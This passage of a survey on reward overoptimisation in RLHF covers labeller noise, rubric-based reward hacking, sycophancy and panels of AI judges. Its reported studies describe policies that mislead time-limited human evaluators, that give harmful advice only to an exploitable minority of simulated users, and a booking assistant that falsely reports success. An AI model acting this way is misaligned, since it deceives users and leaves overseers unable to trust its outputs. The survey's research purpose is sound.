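Proxy error and the labeller's personal taste can together inflate the measured gain. Suppose a proxy's score rises by 3 points when the labeller's own score would rise by 1.5. Suppose also that her scores contain shared quality and taste in the ratio from the earlier best-of-n example, 30% to 40%, and that her occasion noise has averaged out over many labels. Optimisation then raises both parts in proportion, so another person's score would rise by only 0.64 points. In a gold-model experiment, half of the proxy's gain would appear real, but people other than the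 labeller would see only about a fifth of it.

The sponge riddle is a small example of the labeller gap. The proxy selected an answer about a pothole from 30,000 candidates. The gold model scored that answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, so the experiment counted the change as an improvement, though hardly any human reader would agree. Gao and colleagues note that labels can differ from what people want, and that their design does not capture this source of overoptimisation.

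Most reward models learn from a group of labellers, whose individual tastes partly cancel out. The labeller gap is then the difference between that group and everyone else, which can still be large. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared populations of annotators and found that they disagreed considerably about individual answers, although rankings of a few models tended to hide this.

### Noisy labels and different labellers

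The simulation *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on both gaps. The researchers trained a small language model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, on preferences from three sources. The first was a group of paid crowdworkers. The second was a single GPT-4 annotator that always gave the same verdict on the same pair of answers. The third was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from three OpenAI models with different instructions. The researchers reversed this pool's choices at random 25% of the time.

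When the reward was learned from the crowdworkers or the noisy pool, answer quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued, but it kept rising when the reward was learned from the single GPT-4 annotator. Dubois and colleagues concluded that a simulation needs the variability of human annotators to reproduce overoptimisation.

A follow-up test points to random noise, rather than differences of opinion, as the main cause of this result. The pool of 13 without random reversals showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n, while the single GPT-4 annotator with reversals did. In the terms used for reviewers, occasion noise mattered much more than differences between raters. Noisy labels make the reward model less accurate, so this is mainly evidence about the proxy gap. It also shows that noise can cause overoptimisation, but is weaker evidence about how much human noise does so, because the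 researchers chose the 25% reversal rate as the lowest they tried that produced the effect.

Over-optimisation does not require noisy labels either, since the gold model's labels in the OpenAI experiments had no noise. Noise probably makes the gold score peak earlier. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that reversing 15% of the labels lowered the gold scores of every training method tested. Human evaluators in the same study found that ordinary reinforcement learning had improved a model after 79 steps but made it much worse after 158, while the proxy's score rose throughout.

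AlpacaFarm's evidence on the labeller gap comes from a smaller comparison, in which crowdworkers judged each trained model's answers against those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the preferences | Share of comparisons won, according to people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators with noise | 43% |

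As judged by people, training on GPT-4's preferences produced about half the improvement that training on human preferences did, and training on the noisy pool produced none. But when the 13 simulated annotators judged without the noise, the best model trained on the noisy pool improved from 37% to 47%. Dubois and colleagues attribute the pool's poor result to overoptimisation, but a gap between the learned reward and the simulated annotators cannot be the whole explanation if their ratings still rose by ten points. Most of the loss seems to come from differences between the simulated annotators' judgments and people's.

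Before training, those labellers had looked like good substitutes for people. They agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. Each row of the table comes from a single model, and each percentage has a standard error of nearly two points, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, a rater that agrees with people about as often as another person does can evidently guide a model towards changes that the rater considers improvements but people do not.

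Simulated annotators and people could agree and still be wrong. Both preferred the longer of two answers more than 60% of the time, and training on human preferences more than doubled the average length of an answer. Dubois and colleagues were unsure whether the trained models had become more accurate, and still found invented facts in their answers. The preference for longer answers may be a shared bias, which neither gap would reveal.

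### Recent tests of both gaps

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated two kinds of failure in one experiment. A model was trained to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing the points a good answer should contain. An AI judge decided which points an answer satisfied, and the reward was the weighted share of those points. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used as the judge in training, then applied the same rubrics.

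The researchers measured the share of points newly credited to the model since the last check that all three held-out judges rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a much stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same sorts, such as crediting an answer that met only one half of a two-part requirement.

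The weak judge's own scores were highest at or near the end of training, so they did not reveal the problem. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors, the same medical model did best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They compared how likely the model was to write a given answer with and without seeing the rubric. Further training no longer helped once these two likelihoods stopped converging, which happened within 100 steps of the peak in the held-out judges' scores.

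To examine the other kind of failure, the researchers asked the three held-out judges to compare the medical model trained under the strong judge with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded the presence of something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

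A stronger judge could not fix this, because it was applying the rubric correctly. The rubric differed from the judges' overall opinions of the answers, much as one labeller's taste can differ from general opinion. However, all of the raters were AI models, and no people judged the answers as a whole. On single rubric points, the models agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

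The most extreme labeller gap appeared when Liu and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The gold judge also gave very high scores to policies trained under these judges, so the proxy gap almost disappeared. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one such policy, they found that it consistently misled the judge instead of doing what users had asked. The proxy had probably copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its preferences. When judges had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores of the policies trained under them again declined.

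Changing the gold judge's instructions several times did not help it detect the trick, and an independent AI judge did no better. On a public creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model's answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above several much larger ones.

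## Training models on human approval

Most of the labellers in the last section were AI models used in place of people. When people do the labelling, it also matters whose approval the policy has learned to get, and whether those people could tell a good answer from a bad one in the time they had.

### Learning who the annotator is

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that models can learn the habits of the people who supply their training data. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on three datasets that crowdworkers wrote. These workers wrote examples and didn't rate anything, but the risk is similar because a few people supplied most of the data. In OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 science questions, one person wrote 24%.

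Including the writer's identity with each question raised BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%, so the identity was a clue to the answer. BERT could also often identify the most prolific writers from the text alone. The researchers then chose five groups of five less prolific writers. For each group, they removed all its questions from the training data and tested BERT on them. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when they removed the same number of questions at random.

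Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers just asked harder questions by moving up to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, though it should hardly have changed if difficulty were the only reason. In the largest dataset, with 400,000 examples from 380 people, the same step made little difference. The researchers recommended testing models on examples from people who had contributed nothing to the training data, in effect using held-out raters.

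Some recent methods are designed to learn how annotators' preferences differ. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses one called LoRe, which replaces the single reward score with a small set of basic scores. The reward for each annotator is a sum of these scores, using that person's own weights. Once a developer has learned the basic scores from a large group, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. This helps a developer serve people who want different things, but it also suggests that one rater's taste takes little data to learn.

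A single reward model trained on many people's judgments may fit none of them well. In *PrefMoE* (2026), a single model did about as well as one with several specialised parts when the comparisons came from 10 annotators, but much worse when the same number of comparisons came from 100. The experiments used simulated control tasks, so the result may not carry over to language models.

### When the model can recognise the rater

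A policy usually has no information about which paid annotator will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. But users who rate a chatbot's replies also write the messages it replies to, and those messages can reveal what sort of person is rating.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users asked for personal advice. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded answers that encouraged harmful choices, and their background descriptions hinted at this preference. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating everyone else appropriately.

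A hypothetical example shows why the other 98% of users don't prevent this. Suppose a harmful answer earns one point more than a sound one from a user in the minority, and one point less from any other user. Giving harmful answers to everyone would change the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96 points. Giving them only to the minority would raise it by 0.02 points, a tiny gain that nothing else in the reward offsets.

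This is the clearest case of fitting to particular raters, because a single policy gives different advice depending on who will rate it. In most studies, a change that one rater likes might also be a real improvement that others have missed. Here the researchers built the differences between raters into the experiment, and the policy's behaviour changed to match them.

Asking more users for ratings would not reveal the problem. A random sample of 50 users has a 64% chance of including somebody from a 2% minority, but that person would approve of the harmful answer, and the others would never see one. To find the problem, an outsider would have to read the minority's conversations. The policy scored about the same after training as before on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

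Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve some public test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. The users were all simulated, and the researchers decided how they would respond, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find an exploitable minority, but not how large that minority is among real users.

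### Evaluators with a few minutes to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a related problem with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy to score well on a reward that stands in for people's judgments. The researchers trained one policy to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then asked people whether 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it were correct.

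The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the passages and gave them three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the readers could finish in that time. For the programs, the researchers recruited 10 students with Python experience, gave them ten minutes each, and let them run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approvals | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | Evaluators who made more errors after training |
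|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Passages, reward model for general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Under the first reward, the evaluators' verdicts on the trained policy were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Most evaluators got worse, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

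For the programming task, the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three easy tests. This reward correlated with an evaluator's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A second evaluator would therefore have tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

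After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The programs written after training were also harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them, so carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' extra errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

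Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. (Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users.) They found that the training code cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the policy could not have worked out the answer. The reward model saw none of the passage. A policy trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it can hardly learn to answer correctly. The original study's first author told them that the reward model did not see the passage because human judges in earlier research had not seen it either.

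The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer policy and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result also depended on the older model or on how it answered.

Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming policy or repeat the human evaluation. The finding that people approved more wrong answers therefore still stands. However, it is better evidence of what can happen when a policy can't learn to answer correctly than of how often ordinary training misleads people. This also happens outside the experiment, because some of the problems developers train on will be too hard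 for the policy.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

Extra time does not help a rater who lacks the necessary information. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, an assistant tried to book tickets, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used an AI judge to remove such conversations from the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

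### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

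The update's automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the experts' doubts and launched the update.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, after monitoring early use, it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

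This failure came from a bias that many users shared, at least in how they rate single replies, and not from one person's taste. The ratings came from many users, and the users in the trial also liked the new model more. Few of those trial users are likely to have supplied much of the training feedback, so they were close to held-out raters. OpenAI still considered the model worse. The expert testers were judging it against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, which may be why they noticed something that the ratings did not show.

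Neither account gives figures, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI says only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

### How a slight preference grows

A small shared bias can have a large effect on a policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how, starting from the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

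*new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)*

Suppose a user states a false belief, the original policy agrees with it 20% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 52.5% of the time. A standard reward model turns that preference into a reward difference of 0.1. If the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees or corrects, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.1β), where β sets how strongly training favours the reward over staying close to the original policy.

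| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 30 | 83% |

A developer would have trouble noticing a 52.5% preference in a few hundred comparisons because it is so close to an even split. But the preference is consistent, so its effect grows with optimisation. A policy that already gives the correct answer with high probability is much safer. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time at first, the strongest optimisation in the table would raise that to 2%.

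In practice, rewards vary within each group, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement and that this preference shifted the policy's behaviour in every setup they tested.

### Sycophancy measurements from 2026

It is less clear how strongly people prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human preferences. It then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

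| Who made the choices | All claims by users | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers acting as users (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to a public comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. The preference for unwarranted agreement in the last column is more worrying, but it varies widely among the three groups. People who vote for whichever answer they personally like seem to reward unwarranted agreement more than annotators whose task draws attention to differences in values. The groups also saw different questions and answers, so their roles can't fully explain the variation.

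AI judges can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Across 20 such values, a small model trained to follow the instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

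Information about the user had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so models evidently adjust their agreement to the person asking. This is a milder form of what happened with the simulated users.

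Most sycophancy may arise before models are trained on preferences, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. A model normally learns to imitate example answers before it learns from preferences. After the imitation stage, these models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase, from 82% to 94% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came when one model trained on rewards from automatic checks.

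This is consistent with the mathematical result that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward, because these models' preference data may have favoured agreement only slightly. Human approval could still be a more distant cause, since developers choose the example answers, and some come from existing models that may already have learned to please people. Even so, the finding is a good reason for anyone trying to reduce sycophancy to look beyond the preference data.

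Exact percentages for sycophancy deserve some caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing a belief as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy. It also notes that researchers often use AI judges without checking them against people's judgments.

Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy directly in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions and with three sets of instructions, which ranged from putting accuracy first to agreeing almost always. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy topics with one of the four versions and rated it on five-point scales. Another 198 people each used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written, which an AI grader scored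 from 0 to 5.

| Instructions | Accuracy after challenges | Respect, compared with accuracy first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy first | Gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Be supportive | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Agree almost always | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People rated the most accurate version lowest. Their ratings of the version that nearly always gave in did not differ significantly from their ratings of the version without instructions, although the version that gave in was 51 points less accurate under pressure. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either.

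These people discussed questions of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and never saw the factual test, so they were not knowingly choosing wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effects of disagreement from those of a colder tone, and an assistant that corrected people warmly might score better. Still, the ratings show that somebody who picked a version by user satisfaction would have had no reason to pick the most accurate one.

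### Telling the failures apart

Approval can rise without quality improving when a model has learned to match one rater's taste, to exploit a weakness that most raters share, or to take advantage of what raters can't check.

| What the model has fitted | Would another rater approve under the same conditions? | Would the same rater approve after a full check? |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's taste | Often not | Yes |
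| A weakness most raters share | Usually | Often |
| Raters' lack of time or information | Usually | No |

Only fitting to a reviewer's taste reliably shows up as disagreement between raters. The advice that appealed to just 2% of simulated users belongs in that row, but the policy showed it only to people who would approve. The failure of the GPT-4o update came mainly from a weakness that raters share, since people can enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. Some users may also have changed their minds after a few days, which would put part of that failure in the last row.

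The evaluators who had three minutes per passage also belong in the last row. The correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so many of the evaluators would probably have rejected the wrong answers with time to finish reading. More time would not have helped the simulated customers whose bookings failed, because they needed to see the booking record.

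## Adding raters: panels, ensembles and held-out judges

Asking more raters is the obvious protection against one rater's taste, and averaging their scores also reduces occasion noise. It protects less than the number of raters suggests, because raters tend to make some of the same mistakes. If *n* raters' errors are equally large and every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is as accurate as the average of

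*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

raters with unrelated errors. Nine raters with an error correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones, and a thousand would be worth barely 2. The Spearman–Brown formula used for grant reviewers is the special case in which ρ is zero.

Here ρ is the correlation between the raters' errors, not their scores. Two excellent raters have highly correlated scores because both judge quality accurately, and that is not a problem. A second rater adds less only if she is wrong about the same work as the first, and measuring that requires some work whose quality is already known.

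Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the limit by splitting each rater's error into a part *c* that all raters share and a part *u* of the rater's own:

*variance of the panel's error = variance of c + (variance of u) / n*

Adding raters shrinks only the last term. Disagreement within the panel comes entirely from *u*. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal *c*.

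In the earlier best-of-16 example, shared quality made up 30% of the variance in one rater's scores. To see how averaging affects the gain, suppose that a third of that 30% is really a bias the raters share, such as a liking for confident prose, and that a panel picks the draft with the highest average score. Gains are measured in standard deviations of a single rater's scores.

| Raters | Gain the panel reports | From quality | From shared bias | From tastes and noise |
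|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0 |

A panel of nine raters chooses a better draft than one rater does, and its average score overstates that draft's quality by much less. But confident prose adds more to the chosen draft's score, because averaging reduces the raters' individual errors and leaves their shared bias toward such prose. This example is mild, since the raters' errors correlate at only 0.125.

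### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers can apply the same idea to reward models by training several, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores. Suppose four of five reward models give an answer a score of 2, while the fifth gives it 7 because of some quirk. All five give a second answer a score of 2.5.

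| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 |
| Worst case (lowest score) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Uncertainty-weighted (mean minus half the variance) | 1 | 2.5 |

The mean still rewards the policy for exploiting the one faulty model, and the other two rules do not.

The experiment followed the gold-model design of the OpenAI study, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies. The proxies learned from the same labels but saw them in different orders and started from different random values. In best-of-n selection, ensembles beat the average single proxy by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong. With those wrong labels, the gold score eventually fell when answers were chosen by the proxies' mean score, but it did not fall under the two cautious rules, even with 12,500 answers to choose from.

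In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it entirely also required a small KL penalty. With a single proxy, stopping it required a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance. Adding a fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but adding a fifth made almost no difference.

These are good results, but like the other gold-model experiments, this one measured only the proxy gap.

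In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and reached a less encouraging conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

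This variety made ensembles useful. In one test, reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those from the original policy.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

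The best ensemble cut the losses by about a third but did not prevent five kinds of reward hacking that the researchers found by inspecting the trained policies. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids the risk of getting them wrong.

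Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so no way of combining their scores would have helped much. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree on borderline cases, which signals uncertainty. But optimisation moves the policy far from the training data, where the members may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share one network and differ only in their final layer or in small add-on modules, and others that developers merge by averaging their parameters. These methods usually share one pretrained model, so they lose the variety that helped most in the Reddit test.

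*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains carry over to the true reward if the proxy is close to it on average, and derives how quickly averaging an ensemble brings the proxy closer. In practice, errors shared by the ensemble's members limit how close it can get. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using the average rating from four models from different developers as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising.

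### Whether a panel of AI judges beats one

Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In three of the tests, the judges had to identify the relation between short pieces of text, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A fourth used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The last row below adds the three newer leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested on similar pairs. Its final figure assumes each of these three models is right 92% of the time.

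| Task | Worth, in independent judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
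| Which answer is better? (three newer judges) | 1.41 | 93.3% | About 93% | 98% |

The nine judges were thus equivalent to about two independent judges. On the first task, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those, compared with an expected 0.02% or so if their errors were independent. Ambiguous items explain only part of this, since the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also tried giving more accurate judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical mistakes. The methods that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual vote and a vote by independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

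On the three text tasks, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators. The comparison with AI judges is rough because this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and uses their own majority view as the correct answer.

Using judges from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models by the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, make more similar errors, but so do accurate models in general. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In Hossain and colleagues' own tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models.

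The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07, so adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three best models alone (93.3%). On a second set of pairs, about safety, the leading models were less accurate and the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number measures how much independent information a panel has about its average error, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

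A panel can be less accurate than its best member even when the judges' errors are uncorrelated. If three independent judges are right 95%, 80% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.4% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one. But identifying the best judge can be difficult. Kohli's was a Qwen model on one task and a Claude model on another, and finding this out required labelled examples. Without such examples, a panel is still good protection against choosing a poor judge.

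Other studies found more benefit from panels. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, 21 combinations of models and instructions were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges contradict themselves, for example by changing their choice when two answers swap places. Panels of three had 2% to 15% fewer contradictions than their best member, though this does not imply that they made fewer mistakes. When copies of one model debated before deciding, contradictions mostly became more frequent, in one case by 158%.

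The money for extra judges may be better spent on a single, more capable judge. Landesberg had two cheap judges each choose the best of four answers and measured the results with a stronger model, GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini achieved 52% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. GPT-4.1-nano, which costs about a fifth as much, achieved 2%.

Asking the same judge more often is also a poor substitute. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model to look for the best of 20 sets of instructions through repeated comparisons. On a geometry task, the set it ranked first stayed at about sixth to eighth place in true accuracy however many comparisons it made, while a judge that was always right would have found the best set by the fourth round. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was much more accurate on the same task.

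Even so, a stronger judge may only reduce how much a model learns to fool it during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on mathematics problems against single judges that could not see the correct answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, but none of the 12 combinations of model and judge improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. Within a model family, the trained models fooled the larger judge less.

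### Panels, unanimity and rotation during revision

An author who revises for a panel can respond to all of its members. In the earlier example of revising on one reviewer's comments, edits to suit her taste raised her score twice as fast as edits for quality, and quality supplied a fifth of the gain. Suppose the author instead has to raise the average score of a fixed panel of *n* raters, each with a separate taste. An edit that suits one rater then adds only 2/*n* points to the average, while an edit for quality still adds 1. By the same calculation, quality's share of the gain is *n*/(*n* + 4), which is 43% for three raters and 69% for nine.

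This is a large improvement, but it disappears if the raters share a weakness. Suppose they all like confident prose, and writing more confidently raises each rater's score as fast as catering to that rater's individual taste does. Quality's share of the gain becomes *n*/(5*n* + 4), which is 18% for nine raters and stays below 20% for any number. With nine raters, 73% of the gain comes from confident prose. A fixed panel therefore protects well against individual tastes but makes a shared weakness the best thing to exploit.

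Requiring every rater to approve gives the same shares if all of them start equally far from approving, but it changes how many reports pass. The next table uses three raters who each pass 60% of good work and 20% of bad work, as in the earlier examples. The last column gives the likelihood ratio if a tenth of bad work has a flaw that no rater can see. The raters treat that work as good, and each rater's overall pass rates stay the same.

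| Work passes if | Good work passing | Bad work passing | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Likelihood ratio, with hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen rater approves | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| At least one of three approves | 94% | 49% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Two of three approve | 65% | 10% | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| All three approve | 22% | 0.8% | 27 | 8.6 |

Requiring unanimous approval gives the strongest evidence, but hidden flaws also weaken that evidence the most. With flaws of this kind, the ratio cannot exceed 10, no matter how many raters all approve. Requiring unanimity also rejects 78% of good work, so the author will usually have to revise, and the rejections and revisions change the evidence again.

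Another option is to send each new draft to a different rater. No single rater's taste guides the work for long, and the rater who finally approves it has not shaped the earlier drafts. But if the author stops at the first approval, the rule amounts to "at least one approves", which is the weakest in the table for a draft that never changes. Raters also differ in severity, so a draft may score higher than the previous one because the new rater is more generous, and the author may drop a good change because the next rater is harsh.

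If a developer training a model picks one of several judges at random to score each answer, the expected reward equals the panel's mean score. Each answer needs only one judge, but the reward is noisier, and the model gains just as much as before from exploiting any weakness the judges share.

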